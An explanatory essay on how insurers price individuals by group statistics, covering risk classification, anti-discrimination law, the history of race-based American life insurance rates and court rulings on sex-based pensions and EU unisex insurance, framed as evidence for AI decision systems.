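# When AI systems may act on group statistics about individuals: the evidence from insurance

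## How a statistic about a group becomes a decision about a person

Group inference means predicting something about a person from how often it happens among people who share some of that person's characteristics. Banks use it to predict who will default, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and welfare agencies to identify claims that may be fraudulent. Machine-learning systems now make many of these predictions, but insurers have openly priced people this way for more than a century. They have had to defend the practice to legislatures, judges and customers, so insurance provides a long record of what happens when a society allows, limits or bans such inferences.

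Insurers sort people into classes by expected loss and treat each class differently, usually in price or access. They call this risk classification. An insurer chooses rating factors, characteristics such as age or postcode that it uses to set a price. It counts the past claims of people with each combination of factors and charges a new customer according to the count for their combination.

A machine-learning model does the same job as the insurer's table but is harder to read. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how developers usually build one. They start from past cases, each with a list of characteristics and a known outcome, and fit a mathematical function that links the two. For a new person, the function returns a score. It may combine hundreds of characteristics in ways too complex to print on a page, but the score means the same thing as a cell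 in the insurer's table. A score of 10% is correct if about one in ten of the people who receive it go on to have the outcome, and statisticians call a model calibrated if its scores pass this test. Neither the table nor the model includes the person's own outcome, which nobody knows yet.

### Two groups of drivers

Suppose an insurer has sorted 2,000 drivers into two classes of 1,000, A and B. In a year, 5% of class A and 10% of class B make a claim, nobody claims twice, and every claim costs £4,000.

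| | Class A | Class B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the year | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total cost | £200,000 | £400,000 | £600,000 |
| Cost per driver | £200 | £400 | £300 |
| Drivers who make no claim | 950 | 900 | 1,850 |

The actuarially fair premium equals the expected claims of the class to which the insurer assigns the buyer. In this example, it is £200 for class A and £400 for class B. Real premiums also cover expenses and profit. Frees and Huang (2021), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, trace this narrow sense of "fair" to the seventeenth-century mathematics of lotteries, in which players could accept a game as fair if their chances were equal beforehand, whoever won.

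The insurer could instead charge everyone £300 and still collect the £600,000 it needs. Each class A driver would then pay £100 more than the expected cost of their claims, and each class B driver £100 less. This transfer between people who have different expected losses but pay the same price is called a cross-subsidy, and here it moves £100,000 a year from class A to class B. A single price can also lead to adverse selection, the tendency of people with higher expected losses to buy more cover when the price does not reflect their risk. If people with lower expected losses buy less or leave, the average cost of those who remain rises and the insurer has to raise the price.

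The last row of the table matters most to the person charged the premium. Nine in ten members of the "high-risk" class make no claim that year, and a third of all claims come from the class with the low price. So £400 can be exactly the right price for class B even though most of its members cause none of the losses the class pays for. This alone is not objectionable, because the premium buys protection during the year. A homeowner whose house did not burn down has no grievance against the fire insurer.

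An insurer can vary a price with the probability of a claim, but in the simplest rule that Baumann describes for yes-or-no decisions, the decision-maker sets a threshold and treats everyone above it alike. If the threshold is 8%, a person with a score of 10% faces the same refusal, arrest or fraud investigation as a person with a score of 90%. An insurer that refuses all drivers above that threshold turns away all 1,000 people in class B to avoid 100 claims. The other 900 are false positives, people the system flags who do not have the predicted outcome.

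The choice of class creates a further difficulty. Suppose that half of class B often drives at night and claims at a rate of 15%, while the other half claims at 5%. Splitting the class changes the fair premium from £400 for everyone to £600 for the night drivers and £200 for the rest, although no driver has changed. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. One individual belongs to many classes, and each gives its own probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things that people construct and then check against observed frequencies, and argues that on this view the reference class problem is not really a problem. Even if this settles the philosophical question, the driver's premium still depends on which class the insurer chose.

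An insurer can't avoid relying on group statistics by splitting classes until each holds one person, because small classes provide too little data to estimate risk reliably. If each of 20 drivers has a 10% chance of making a claim in a year, there is about a 12% chance that none of them will. An insurer that relied only on that year's claims would then price their risk at zero. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, a draft standard released for comment in 2023, therefore tells American actuaries to weigh how similar the members of a class are against whether there is enough data on the class to support reliable estimates.

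### Which differences count as discrimination

Actuaries call any difference in treatment "discrimination", good or bad, but in equality law the word means a wrong. The law starts from a list of protected characteristics, which are traits for which it limits differences in treatment. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership.

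Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Under the British Act, someone accused of direct discrimination by age can argue that the treatment was "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", but this defence is not available for race or sex. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The proportionality defence is available here for every characteristic. An insurer that charges men more because they are men discriminates directly. An insurer that charges by postcode applies one rule to everybody, but it may have to justify that rule if the postcodes with higher premiums are home mainly to one ethnic group.

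Postcode may also be a proxy, meaning a permitted variable that predicts at least partly because it stands in for a prohibited one. Proxies are easy to confuse with variables that only produce unequal results. *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda, 2022), a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, gives the example of a minority whose members are younger on average than the general population. Young drivers pay more for car insurance, so the minority pays more on average, even if age predicts accidents equally well within every ethnic group. A variable that is purely a proxy for race, by contrast, stops predicting once the analyst compares people of the same race.

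Chibanda also found that the parties to the American debate disagreed on whether proxy discrimination requires intent. The insurers' trade association held that it does, while the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, also counted unintended effects. If intent is required, the definition may not cover a model that selects its own variables from thousands, since there may be no intent to find.

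An insurer can remove group differences from a tariff by merging classes until each contains a similar mix of protected groups. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) prove that beyond a certain threshold of similarity, premiums must depart from the prices that match individual risk. If class B in the example held more members of a protected group than class A, merging the two would remove that difference but move every driver's premium £100 away from the one that matched their class.

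### The cost rule in American insurance law

In 1945 the US Congress left insurance regulation to the states through the McCarran-Ferguson Act, on terms that pushed them to legislate quickly, and by 1950 every state had a law on insurance rates. Most of these laws prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The last phrase has a technical meaning based on cost. Under the *2023 Nebraska Revised Statutes*, which are typical, premiums are unfairly discriminatory when price differences "fail to equitably reflect" differences in expenses or expected losses. An insurer may therefore charge class A £200 and class B £400 if their costs differ accordingly, but may not charge two drivers of identical risk £400 and £450.

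According to *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (Shapo, 2020), the states modelled their rule against unfair discrimination in insurance on a federal statute under which a seller who charges two buyers different prices for the same goods must be able to point to a difference in cost. Courts have interpreted the rule similarly. In 1976 Oregon's highest court contrasted the state's civil rights law on public accommodations, which forbade all discrimination, with its insurance law, which forbade only unfair discrimination. In 1983 a Florida appeals court ruled against the state's insurance commissioner, who had tried to ban sex, marital status and school results as rating factors because they do not cause accidents. The court held that predictive accuracy was the proper measure. Under the actuaries' draft standard, an actuary should likewise have a rational explanation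 for using a characteristic but need not demonstrate a causal relationship.

A rule based only on cost would let insurers price by race wherever the claims data supported it. Chibanda notes that the 1945 Act, which predates the Civil Rights Act by nineteen years, did not forbid this. Legislatures therefore add exceptions for particular factors that they judge too unjust to use, however well those factors predict claims. Shapo, a lawyer and former regulator, thinks the law consists only of the cost rule and these exceptions, and he rejects any further step that would test neutral factors for their effect on protected groups. Decades of cases support his reading of state law, but it is disputed. In 2013 the federal housing department issued a rule that applied disparate impact to home insurance, and the *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), a model law from the National Council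 of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) for states to copy, classes proxy discrimination as unfairly discriminatory in all kinds of insurance.

### How uneven the exceptions are

In *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2014) collected the statutes in force in 2012 in all fifty states and Washington, D.C., to find out which exceptions the states had made. They covered nine traits in five lines of insurance (life, health, disability, car, and other property and liability), for a total of 2,295 combinations of jurisdiction, trait and line. They rated each combination on a six-step scale from express permission to outright ban, then checked court and agency rulings, which changed only 16 of the ratings.

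| Trait | Jurisdictions (of 51) that ban it in all five lines | Treatment in particular lines |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 12 | No ban in car insurance in 23, or in property insurance in 17 |
| National origin | 12 | Close to race in every line |
| Religion | 10 | Close to race in every line |
| Sexual orientation | 6 | 15 ban it in health insurance |
| Genetic tests | 1 | 48 ban them in health insurance, 2 in life insurance |
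| Sex | 0 | 9 ban it in car insurance; 50 expressly permit it in life insurance |
| Age | 0 | 9 ban it in car insurance; 39 expressly permit it in life insurance |
| Credit score | 0 | Very few bans in any line |
| Postcode | 0 | 2 ban it in property insurance |

Avraham and colleagues had predicted that every state would ban the use of race, national origin and religion in every line of insurance, which was also the common belief among teachers of insurance law. But more than half the jurisdictions had no ban on using race in life, health and disability insurance, and only Kansas and Montana had a general civil rights provision broad enough that it might fill the gap. The researchers suspect that virtually no insurer now rates people openly by race, so the missing bans are poor evidence of what insurers do and better evidence that legislators work piecemeal.

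Some of the pattern does not look accidental. Life insurance was the least restricted line, and because buyers can hold several life policies at once and sell them to investors, a ban on a useful rating factor exposes insurers to more adverse selection there. Limits on the use of sex were tightest in property insurance, where the researchers had expected sex to predict nothing. One explanation they offer is that legislators like to pass bans that no insurer opposes. If that is right, the restrictions depend on their cost to the industry as well as on how unjust it is to use the trait, though one year's statutes are not enough to separate the two. The scale also has a weakness, because many of its intermediate limits require only proof of a statistical correlation, which an insurer with good data can supply, so Avraham and colleagues treat an outright ban as the threshold that matters.

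### The arguments in brief

The first argument for group inference is accuracy. People whose class claims twice as often have twice the expected cost, and a price that ignores this makes other people pay for it. The second argument is adverse selection. Insurers that are not allowed to use what customers know about themselves risk losing the customers whose low claims keep the price down. Defenders add that every alternative also relies on generalization, since even a driving test or a clean record predicts a person's accidents next year only through what happened to other people with the same result.

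Critics answer that each person has a claim to be treated as an individual and should not have to pay for what others in a group have done. Where past injustice has left a group poorer, sicker or more heavily policed, decisions based on its statistics extend that injustice. People don't control their race, their genes or the sex they were born with, so charging them more on these grounds neither reflects a choice nor encourages a better one. A trait can also correlate with risk without causing it. In an example from Avraham and colleagues, recent immigrants crash more often only because many of them learned to drive on the left, but those who learned on the right pay the higher premium too.

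## Race in American life insurance, 1881 to the 2000s

For most of a century, many American life insurers gave Black customers less cover than white customers for the same premium. They defended the difference by citing death rates that were broadly correct, so the case is a hard test of the argument that accurate group statistics justify treating individuals differently.

### From equal prices to two thirds

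In the 1870s American insurers began to sell small life policies door to door to low-paid workers, who bought them mainly to pay for a last illness and a decent burial. Agents called every week to collect a few cents for each member of the household. The trade called this industrial insurance, and Prudential, Metropolitan Life and John Hancock came to dominate it. Prudential and Metropolitan at first charged Black and white customers the same (Heen 2009, *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates*). *A Simple Act of Justice* (Katzenstein 2019) attributes this to inexperience rather than principle. Very few Black Americans had been able to afford ordinary life insurance, so insurers had not had to consider Black death rates.

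From 28 March 1881 Prudential paid the families of Black adults one third less for the same weekly premium and raised the premium for Black infants from three cents a week to five, citing "excessive mortality". Metropolitan had stopped taking Black applicants a few months earlier, and when it took them again in November 1881, it offered two thirds of the white benefit. Getting two thirds of the benefit for the same premium made each dollar of cover 50% more expensive.

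In 1884 Massachusetts banned racial differences in life insurance premiums and benefits, after Julius Chappelle, the only Black member of its House, introduced a bill to do so. A company that refused a Black applicant also had to supply, on request, a doctor's certificate that it had done so because of health and not colour. Seven more northern states passed similar laws by 1902, though Rhode Island soon repealed its own.

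These laws regulated prices but could not make companies seek Black customers. Most companies told their agents in those states to stop soliciting them, which came close to refusing to sell because agents sold policies door to door. Prudential stopped soliciting Black customers everywhere. Metropolitan kept charging Black customers more where the law allowed it. In 1894, after requiring a full medical examination of every Black applicant, it returned to equal premiums and resumed soliciting in the states that banned the higher price. In 1907, new company figures still showed much higher Black mortality, and Metropolitan introduced separate "substandard" plans. Agents earned no commission on standard policies sold to Black customers.

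John Hancock never had separate price lists for Black and white customers, according to an expert witness it later hired. It did not seek Black customers, and it paid no commission on their policies until about 1953. By 1967 it had sold some 70 million industrial policies. About 550,000 went to Black customers, 400,000 of them in 1954 or later. In 1935 New York tried to close the commission loophole by banning racial differences in agents' pay. In response, Metropolitan stopped soliciting Black customers in the state for any kind of life insurance.

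### Hoffman's statistics and Miller's reply

In 1896 Prudential's statistician, Frederick Hoffman, published a theory to support the practice in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. He wrote that he was free of personal bias because he was German by birth, and that he relied on statistics alone so that readers could draw their own conclusions. He used the 1890 census, death records from ten large cities and army doctors' measurements of Civil War soldiers. In the ten cities, 32.6 per thousand Black residents died each year, compared with 20.1 per thousand white residents. The army doctors recorded an average lung capacity of 163.5 cubic inches for Black soldiers and 184.7 for white soldiers.

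Hoffman concluded from this that inherited "race traits", rather than how people lived, caused the higher death rate, and that Black Americans were heading for extinction. According to *Race and Mortality* (1902), a journal note on one of his later articles, he still thought it "the height of folly" to grant both races equal insurance rates.

In 1897 Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, went through Hoffman's evidence chapter by chapter in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. He started with the census, which showed that growth in the Black population had slowed gradually over seventy years, from about 30% a decade to 22%, and then dropped to 13.5% in the decade before 1890. He thought an undercount in the South was a more likely explanation for the drop than a sudden biological collapse. He also objected that Hoffman's death rates came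 from large cities, where less than 12% of Black Americans lived.

Miller's most damaging point was that Hoffman had never compared Black people with white people living in the same conditions. Hoffman himself reported that half of the Black children who died had never seen a doctor. The army came closest to a fair comparison, because its soldiers were of similar age and initial health and had the same food, work and medical care. The death rate of Black soldiers averaged 9.1 per thousand from 1883 to 1892 but had fallen to 5.0 by 1895, below the rate for white soldiers. One good year among men picked for their fitness proves little about a whole population, but it is hard to reconcile with a fatal inherited weakness. The Black death rate in Memphis, which fell by half in about ten years, is also hard to reconcile with one. Miller added that Munich and Breslau, in Hoffman's home country,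 had death rates as high as those of Black residents in Washington.

Some of his evidence was weaker. He pointed out that Mississippi and South Carolina recorded lower death rates than Massachusetts in 1880, but deaths in the rural South often went unrecorded. He also found that in 1892 Hoffman had blamed Black mortality mainly on bad housing, poverty and ignorance of the laws of health, an explanation Hoffman rejected in 1896.

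Miller undermined Hoffman's explanation of the gap in the cities and his forecast that it would end in extinction, but he did not show that the gap itself was false. Heen reports that Hoffman's book still made it harder for Black-owned insurers to raise capital. These insurers had grown up to serve the customers the big companies avoided.

### Equal prices came before equal death rates

A 1939 report to state insurance regulators put the death rate of Black industrial policyholders 83% above that of white ones on average, and at more than double between the ages of 10 and 40. Both groups were living longer, but the ratio of their death rates had barely changed in thirteen years. Civil rights groups had been pressing the companies since the mid-1930s, and in 1947 a union of office workers began a letter-writing campaign against Metropolitan.

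In 1948 Metropolitan relented and began to equalize future death benefits on its existing industrial policies. It also stopped selling substandard plans. The racial gap in death rates had not closed, but death rates had fallen for everyone, and the new tables produced lower prices than either of the old ones. The company could therefore charge Black and white customers the same price without raising anybody's premium, though white customers got a smaller price cut than they would otherwise have had.

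The rest of the industry followed in about 1961 with a single table for industrial insurance. Its makers used only the records of white policyholders at eighteen companies and added a safety margin, partly to allow for companies with more Black customers. They warned in their report that overall mortality might even rise as insurers sold more policies to Black customers on standard terms. Metropolitan kept recording applicants' race and setting different medical requirements for Black applicants until at least the mid-1960s.

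Heen attributes the change to the discrediting of biological theories of race after the Second World War, the civil rights movement and a changing market. Because these happened together, their separate effects can't be determined from the history. Falling mortality made the reform cheap, and the three big companies were about to leave industrial insurance anyway. But the gap in death rates did not have to disappear first, and in Heen's account the industry changed its view of what caused the gap.

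Some insurers kept collecting race-based premiums on old policies after the reform. In a 1988 survey by state regulators, 52 of 2,753 life insurers said they had at some time charged such premiums, and 22 were still collecting them on policies sold years before. Customers sued under the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which bans racial discrimination in contracts. In 2000 American General agreed to pay $206 million, mainly to Black policyholders in five southern states and their heirs. Some of them had been paying up to a third more than white customers earlier that year. Prudential compensated individual policyholders and gave $500,000 each to two Black organizations. Metropolitan settled in 2002 over practices that ran from 1901 to 1972. It had already set aside $250 million for litigation and regulatory costs, which was not the settlement amount. John Hancock agreed to pay $24.4 million in 2009.

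### Whether a true statistic was enough

John Tarbox, the Massachusetts insurance commissioner, argued the companies' case in 1887. He wrote that equal terms would be right if the races lived equally long, but that they did not, so the state's law "forbids a proper distinction". He thought equal prices were unjust to the longer-lived group, who would pay more than their share.

On average, the 1881 price passes this test, which is also the cost-based test for "unfair discrimination" in American insurance law. The surcharge was 50%, and the death rate in Hoffman's ten cities was 62% higher for Black residents. But the average leaves out a lot. Metropolitan's study of its industrial policyholders from 1911 to 1916 allows two comparisons.

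| Age | Black men's death rate above white men's | White men's death rate above white women's |
|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | more than 100% | more than 13% (from age 20) |
| 25–34 | 54% | 38% |
| 35–44 | 20% | more than 72% |
| 45–64 | 16–17% | at least 12% |
| 65–74 | nearly 6% | at least 12% |

Prudential had cut benefits by the same third at every adult age. If the pattern was similar in 1881, a Black man who bought a policy at 40 paid a 50% surcharge, though his extra risk never exceeded about 20% for the rest of his life. White men between 35 and 44 died at a rate more than 72% above that of white women, yet the industrial companies did not charge them more. They treated white men as the standard and Black customers as a deviation from it. An insurer that followed the claims data would have had to address both gaps.

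Refuting Hoffman's theory of race traits did not by itself refute the surcharge on Black customers, because insurers needed only a reliable difference in death rates to set a higher price, not an explanation of it. Some of the insurers' defenders recognized this. Katzenstein quotes a writer in *The Independent*, a weekly magazine, who in 1898 blamed the gap on the condition of a "down-trodden race" and expected it to disappear in time. Defenders who thought the gap was innate and those who thought it had social causes agreed that Black customers should pay for it.

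The false theory that the weakness was in the race gave insurers no reason to look for healthy Black applicants or to expect improvement. Gale, Logue and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance*, note that insurers did not vary Black customers' rates by income, health or occupation, although mortality differed widely with all three. This is a harsh case of the reference class problem. The companies could have placed a healthy Black clerk in several classes, and they chose the one that cost him most.

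In 1953, Wisconsin's highest court ruled against the commissioner who had denied James Rancher a $1,000 policy from the state's life insurance fund. The commissioner rejected every non-white applicant as substandard, citing mortality among insured Black people that was about 150% of the white rate. The court held that he had not shown that a racial classification was the only one that would serve the fund's purposes. There was evidence that Black applicants who passed proper screening could live as long as white ones.

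But better screening would not have removed the whole difference in mortality. Metropolitan had tried it from 1894, and by 1907 it still found much higher mortality among its Black policyholders. The accuracy argument therefore doesn't support the flat surcharge or Hoffman's theory, but it does support the smaller claim that some gap in expected cost remained after reasonable screening and somebody had to pay for it.

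### Compounding an injustice

Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher at the University of Virginia, has developed an objection that applies even when the insurer is right about the risk. She argues that if an act would compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason against it. One of her examples is a woman whose husband beats her. The woman is more likely to die young, so a life insurer that charges her more is judging the risk correctly. But the insurer is treating her worse because of the wrong done to her, which extends that wrong into another part of her life.

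The industrial policies fit this pattern. Slavery and segregation left Black Americans poorer, in worse housing and with fewer doctors, which shortened their lives. Prudential then used those shorter lives as its reason to pay Black families a third less when a wage earner died. Katzenstein makes the same complaint about the politics of the time, which made the victims of slavery bear its consequences.

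The cause of the gap matters here, though it never mattered for the price. If Hoffman had been right about race traits, there would have been no injustice behind the higher death rate for an insurer to compound. Miller's critique, and later research that pointed the same way, supplied the premise that the higher death rate had unjust causes. On a related point in American constitutional law, *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics* explains that a law may forbid a public insurer to use race whatever the actuarial case for it, and that courts treat racial classifications with suspicion partly because of the history of discrimination.

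T. McCants Stewart, a New York lawyer, was among the Black campaigners against race-based insurance rates in the 1880s and 1890s. An insurance officer had offered him a policy by letter, then refused him the white rate on meeting him. Stewart compared insurance with inns and theatres, which had to serve the whole public. According to Katzenstein, he and his allies attacked race as a marker of risk but did not challenge the principle that all customers should pay for their own risk. Insurers could therefore still use other markers in place of race. In 1940 Travelers refused car insurance to Thurgood Marshall, then a lawyer for the civil rights organization NAACP, because he lived in Harlem, which it called a "congested area". Marshall thought such refusals almost impossible to fight in court, since the company could always give a technical reason.

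### Who should pay

The best reply to Hellman is Tarbox's argument that equal premiums make whoever happens to buy from the same insurer pay part of the cost of making up for slavery and segregation. The white policyholders of an industrial insurer were labourers, miners and domestic workers, many of them immigrants, rather than slaveholders or legislators. If justice requires someone to pay, the obvious candidates are the governments that enforced slavery and segregation and the people who profited from them.

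The effect of charging everyone a single price depends on the mix of customers. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $100 in claims for each white policyholder and $183 for each Black policyholder, using the 83% gap from the 1939 report. About one in eight of Metropolitan's industrial policyholders in the 1911–16 study were Black. With that mix, the single price is about $110, so white customers pay 10% more and Black customers 40% less than under separate prices. At a company where half the customers are Black, the single price is about $142, and white customers can save by moving to a competitor with fewer Black customers. That may be one reason small southern companies were the last to give up separate rates.

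White customers therefore did bear a cost, but it was modest at the largest companies. Separate pricing also burdened innocent people, because it left the whole cost with those who had suffered the injustice. Insurers had accepted other cross-subsidies without complaint. Women paid part of the cost of men's earlier deaths, and neither Prudential nor Metropolitan charged soldiers extra during the war with Spain in 1898.

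Hellman's principle also has a problem of scope. Poverty, dangerous work and bad neighbourhoods often have unjust causes, and an insurer that ignored every factor affected by injustice would have little left to base prices on. Hellman avoids this absurd result by treating the compounding of injustice as a reason to weigh against others, not as a ban, but this leaves open how much weight it should carry. The case for giving it great weight was unusually strong here, because the injustice was enormous and ongoing, and the insurer used membership of the wronged group itself as the rating factor.

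### Whether the bans helped

Even someone who accepts all this might oppose a ban on race-based prices if it drives sellers away, because a policy at a poor price may be better than none. A company that had to charge everyone a price near the cost of insuring white customers expected to lose money on each Black customer. It therefore had a reason to avoid Black customers, and companies in Massachusetts did so.

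Heen does not estimate how many Black households in the states with bans went without cover because of them, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Several things limited it. Industrial insurance was expensive for everyone. In 1906 the lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, put its premiums at double those of comparable ordinary policies. Metropolitan returned to the states with bans after ten years, at equal premiums. Black-owned companies took up some of the demand, and 67 insurers with Black founders were still in business in 1939. But they were not a full substitute. The True Reformers, for example, a large Black mutual aid society based in Virginia, paid out nearly $3 million in benefits before its bank failed in 1910 and its insurance business collapsed.

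Gale and colleagues found that in 2014 Black Americans were somewhat more likely to hold life insurance than white Americans with similar observable characteristics, and that the difference was the same in states with strong and weak laws against racial discrimination by life insurers. But life insurers no longer seem to price openly by race even where the law allows it, so a comparison of states is weak evidence of what a ban would achieve against companies that wanted to price by race, as the Massachusetts companies did in 1884.

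The early bans failed because they regulated prices but left companies free to choose where their agents called and how much the agents earned, so a company could avoid the cost of insuring Black customers by not seeking their business. A shared mortality table removed some of that advantage, because it built the cost of insuring both Black and white customers into the standard that regulators applied to every company. Heen concludes that lasting reform could not come one state or one market at a time.

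## Sex in pensions and car insurance

American insurers kept pricing openly by sex long after most had stopped pricing openly by race. The statistics behind the practice were less disputed than Hoffman's. Women live longer than men on average, and young men cost car insurers more on average than young women. When insurers price by sex, women pay more than men for an annuity, which pays the buyer an income for life, but less for life insurance and, when young, for car insurance, so a ban on the practice saves women money in some markets and costs them money in others.

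### Higher contributions for women

In the early 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension fund for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Men and women of the same age, seniority and salary drew the same monthly pension. The department calculated from mortality tables and its own records that its female employees would live a few years longer on average than the men, so it deducted 14.84% more in contributions from their pay than from the pay of comparable men. In 1973 five employees and their union sued on behalf of the women under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

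The US Supreme Court ruled for the women in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, accepted that women as a class live longer than men. But many women die before the average man does, and those women had taken home less pay for years and would get nothing extra in retirement to make up for it. He compared them with a tall woman who applies for a job that requires height. An employer can't turn her away just because women on average are too short. He wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" is not reason enough to disqualify someone it does not fit.

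The department replied that without the extra charge, men would have to pay for women's longer lives. If everyone earned the same, and men paid $100 and women $114.84, a single rate of about $102.50 would raise the same money. Men would pay 2.5% more and women about 11% less. Stevens doubted that the transfer from men to women was even this large, because the plan also paid benefits to surviving spouses, and the wives of male employees were likely to outlive the husbands of female employees.

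He did not deny that some transfer would remain, but he argued that group insurance is full of such transfers and that only habit makes one look less fair than another. Unmarried workers, for example, help to pay for the pensions of married ones. A study of American deaths in 1949–51 had found that a 20-year-old man could expect to live to 60.6 if he was divorced and 70.9 if he was married, yet the department did not charge married men more. The department also applied its own principle inconsistently, because it funded its death benefit, which is worth less to people who live longer, with equal contributions from men and women.

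Stevens also argued that the department's reasoning would let a pension fund charge by race, because life expectancy differed by race as well as by sex. A white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9. He thought nobody could read the Civil Rights Act to allow pricing by race, and he pointed to the states that had banned higher life insurance prices for Black customers since the nineteenth century.

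The department's last defence was that it had charged for longevity, not sex. The Court answered that longevity depends on many things, and the department had considered only sex. Stevens suggested that smoking, which was more common among men, might explain a significant part of the gap in longevity between men and women. Two researchers concluded that smoking explained almost all of the gap, but others found that men died earlier even among people who had never smoked.

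Chief Justice Warren Burger, joined by William Rehnquist, dissented. He wrote that insurers had used separate tables for men and women since at least 1843, and that sex was the one constant, measurable trait that captured all the causes of the gap in life expectancy, known and unknown. An employer can measure an applicant's height or test her strength, but nobody can find out in advance when she will die. In his view, the department had therefore treated women "as individually as it is possible to do". Justice Harry Blackmun had similar doubts, and voted with the majority on the outcome but did not join its reasoning on discrimination.

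The Court ruled for the women but refused to order refunds. It said fund managers could reasonably have thought the charge lawful, and that sudden liabilities might damage pension funds on which fifty million Americans relied. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that nobody had shown any danger to this particular fund.

### Lower monthly payments for women

After *Manhart*, an employer could no longer require women to pay more than men into a pension. Arizona's pension plan let state employees defer part of their wages and leave the money with one of several companies that the state had chosen. At retirement they could take a lump sum, a fixed income for a fixed number of years, or an annuity. All the companies paid a woman a smaller monthly annuity than a man of the same age who had saved the same amount. Nathalie Norris, who put $199.50 a month into the plan, sued in 1978 on behalf of the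 state's female employees.

The companies distinguished between people of the same age only by sex. They ignored smoking, drinking, weight, and medical and family history. One company used a single table based on men's deaths and treated each woman as if she were a man six years younger.

Arizona argued that its plan treated the sexes equally. A woman's monthly payments were smaller, but she would probably receive more of them, so her annuity was worth as much as a man's on the day she retired. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) the US Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Marshall, writing for the majority on this point, noted that the argument assumed what it had to prove, because the two annuities have the same value only if the insurer may use a person's sex to predict how long they will live, and *Manhart* had held that an employer may not.

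A simplified example shows what each side meant by equality. Suppose a pension scheme has as many men as women, men draw their pensions for 18 years on average and women for 21, and the money earns no interest.

| Design | Paid in by each man | Paid in by each woman | Man's yearly pension | Woman's yearly pension | Average total drawn, man | Average total drawn, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
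| Women pay more (*Manhart*) | $90,000 | $105,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $90,000 | $105,000 |
| Women receive less each month (*Norris*) | $97,500 | $97,500 | $5,417 | $4,643 | $97,500 | $97,500 |
| One table for both sexes | $97,500 | $97,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $90,000 | $105,000 |

Under the first two designs, each sex as a group gets back what it paid in. Under the third, a man and a woman with the same savings get the same yearly income, but the average man draws $7,500 less than he paid in and the average woman $7,500 more. No design can equalize contributions, yearly pensions and average totals at once while women live longer than men. The two rulings together require equal contributions and equal yearly pensions, which leaves the average totals unequal.

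*Implementing Equality in Employee Pension Plans Under Title VII*, a 1985 law journal note on the *Norris* case, describes how the federal agency that enforces Title VII had for years let employers choose between equal contributions and equal benefits, then dropped that choice in 1972. According to the note, lawyers could disagree so sharply about what Congress had wanted because the House added the word "sex" to the bill two days before sending it to the Senate, and senators barely mentioned it in 83 days of debate. Some scholars read the law as protecting each individual woman. Others, led by Spencer Kimball, thought it only barred treating one sex worse than the other overall, which a plan with equal average totals for men and women does not do.

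Justice Lewis Powell had joined the majority in *Manhart* and wrote the dissent in *Norris*. He argued that annuities exist because nobody can measure how long one person will live, so a law about individuals hardly applies to them. Insurers choose age and sex because both are easy to verify, do not change unexpectedly and predict well. He also thought the ruling went against Congress's decision in 1945 to leave insurance to the states, most of which accepted separate tables for men and women as fair. California required insurers to price some products differently by sex. Marshall replied that the case was about an employer, and that insurance companies could still sell sex-based annuities directly to individuals.

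That reply left a large gap in the protection. An employer could still pay each retiree an equal lump sum and let them buy an annuity on the open market, where a woman would get smaller payments. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote decided the case, compared this to an employer who pays equal wages in a town where the shops charge women more. That employer has done nothing wrong, and Title VII does not apply to the shops.

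### One price across the European Union

A 2004 European directive required equal treatment of men and women in the sale of goods and services, and made unisex premiums and benefits the rule for insurance. Article 5(2) allowed member states to opt out where sex was a "determining factor" in the risk and reliable published statistics supported the difference. Every member state used the opt-out for some or all kinds of insurance, according to *ECJ Finally Paves the Way for Unisex Premiums and Benefits in Insurance*, a note in the German Law Journal. Belgium used it for life insurance. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats and two men, Yann van Vugt and Charles Basselier, asked Belgium's constitutional court to strike down the Belgian law, and that court asked the European Court of Justice whether the opt-out itself was valid.

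Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the judges, criticized the statistic more directly than the American judges had. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes her view that insurers made a "sweeping assumption" in attributing differences in risk mainly to sex. She argued that life expectancy depends strongly on economic and social conditions and on personal habits, and that both sexes now held stressful jobs, smoked, drank and played sport. She called sex "a kind of substitute criterion" for these factors. Out-Law News, the firm's news service, reported at the time that she would have accepted unequal treatment only for biological differences that insurers could clearly demonstrate.

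The judges reached the same result on narrower grounds in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). They reasoned that the directive's text set unisex pricing as the goal and described the opt-out as an exemption, which implied that men and women are in comparable situations when they buy insurance. An exemption with no time limit therefore worked against that goal and breached the ban on sex discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012, five years after the deadline for member states to apply the directive. This gave insurers less than two years to adjust, rather than the three Kokott had suggested.

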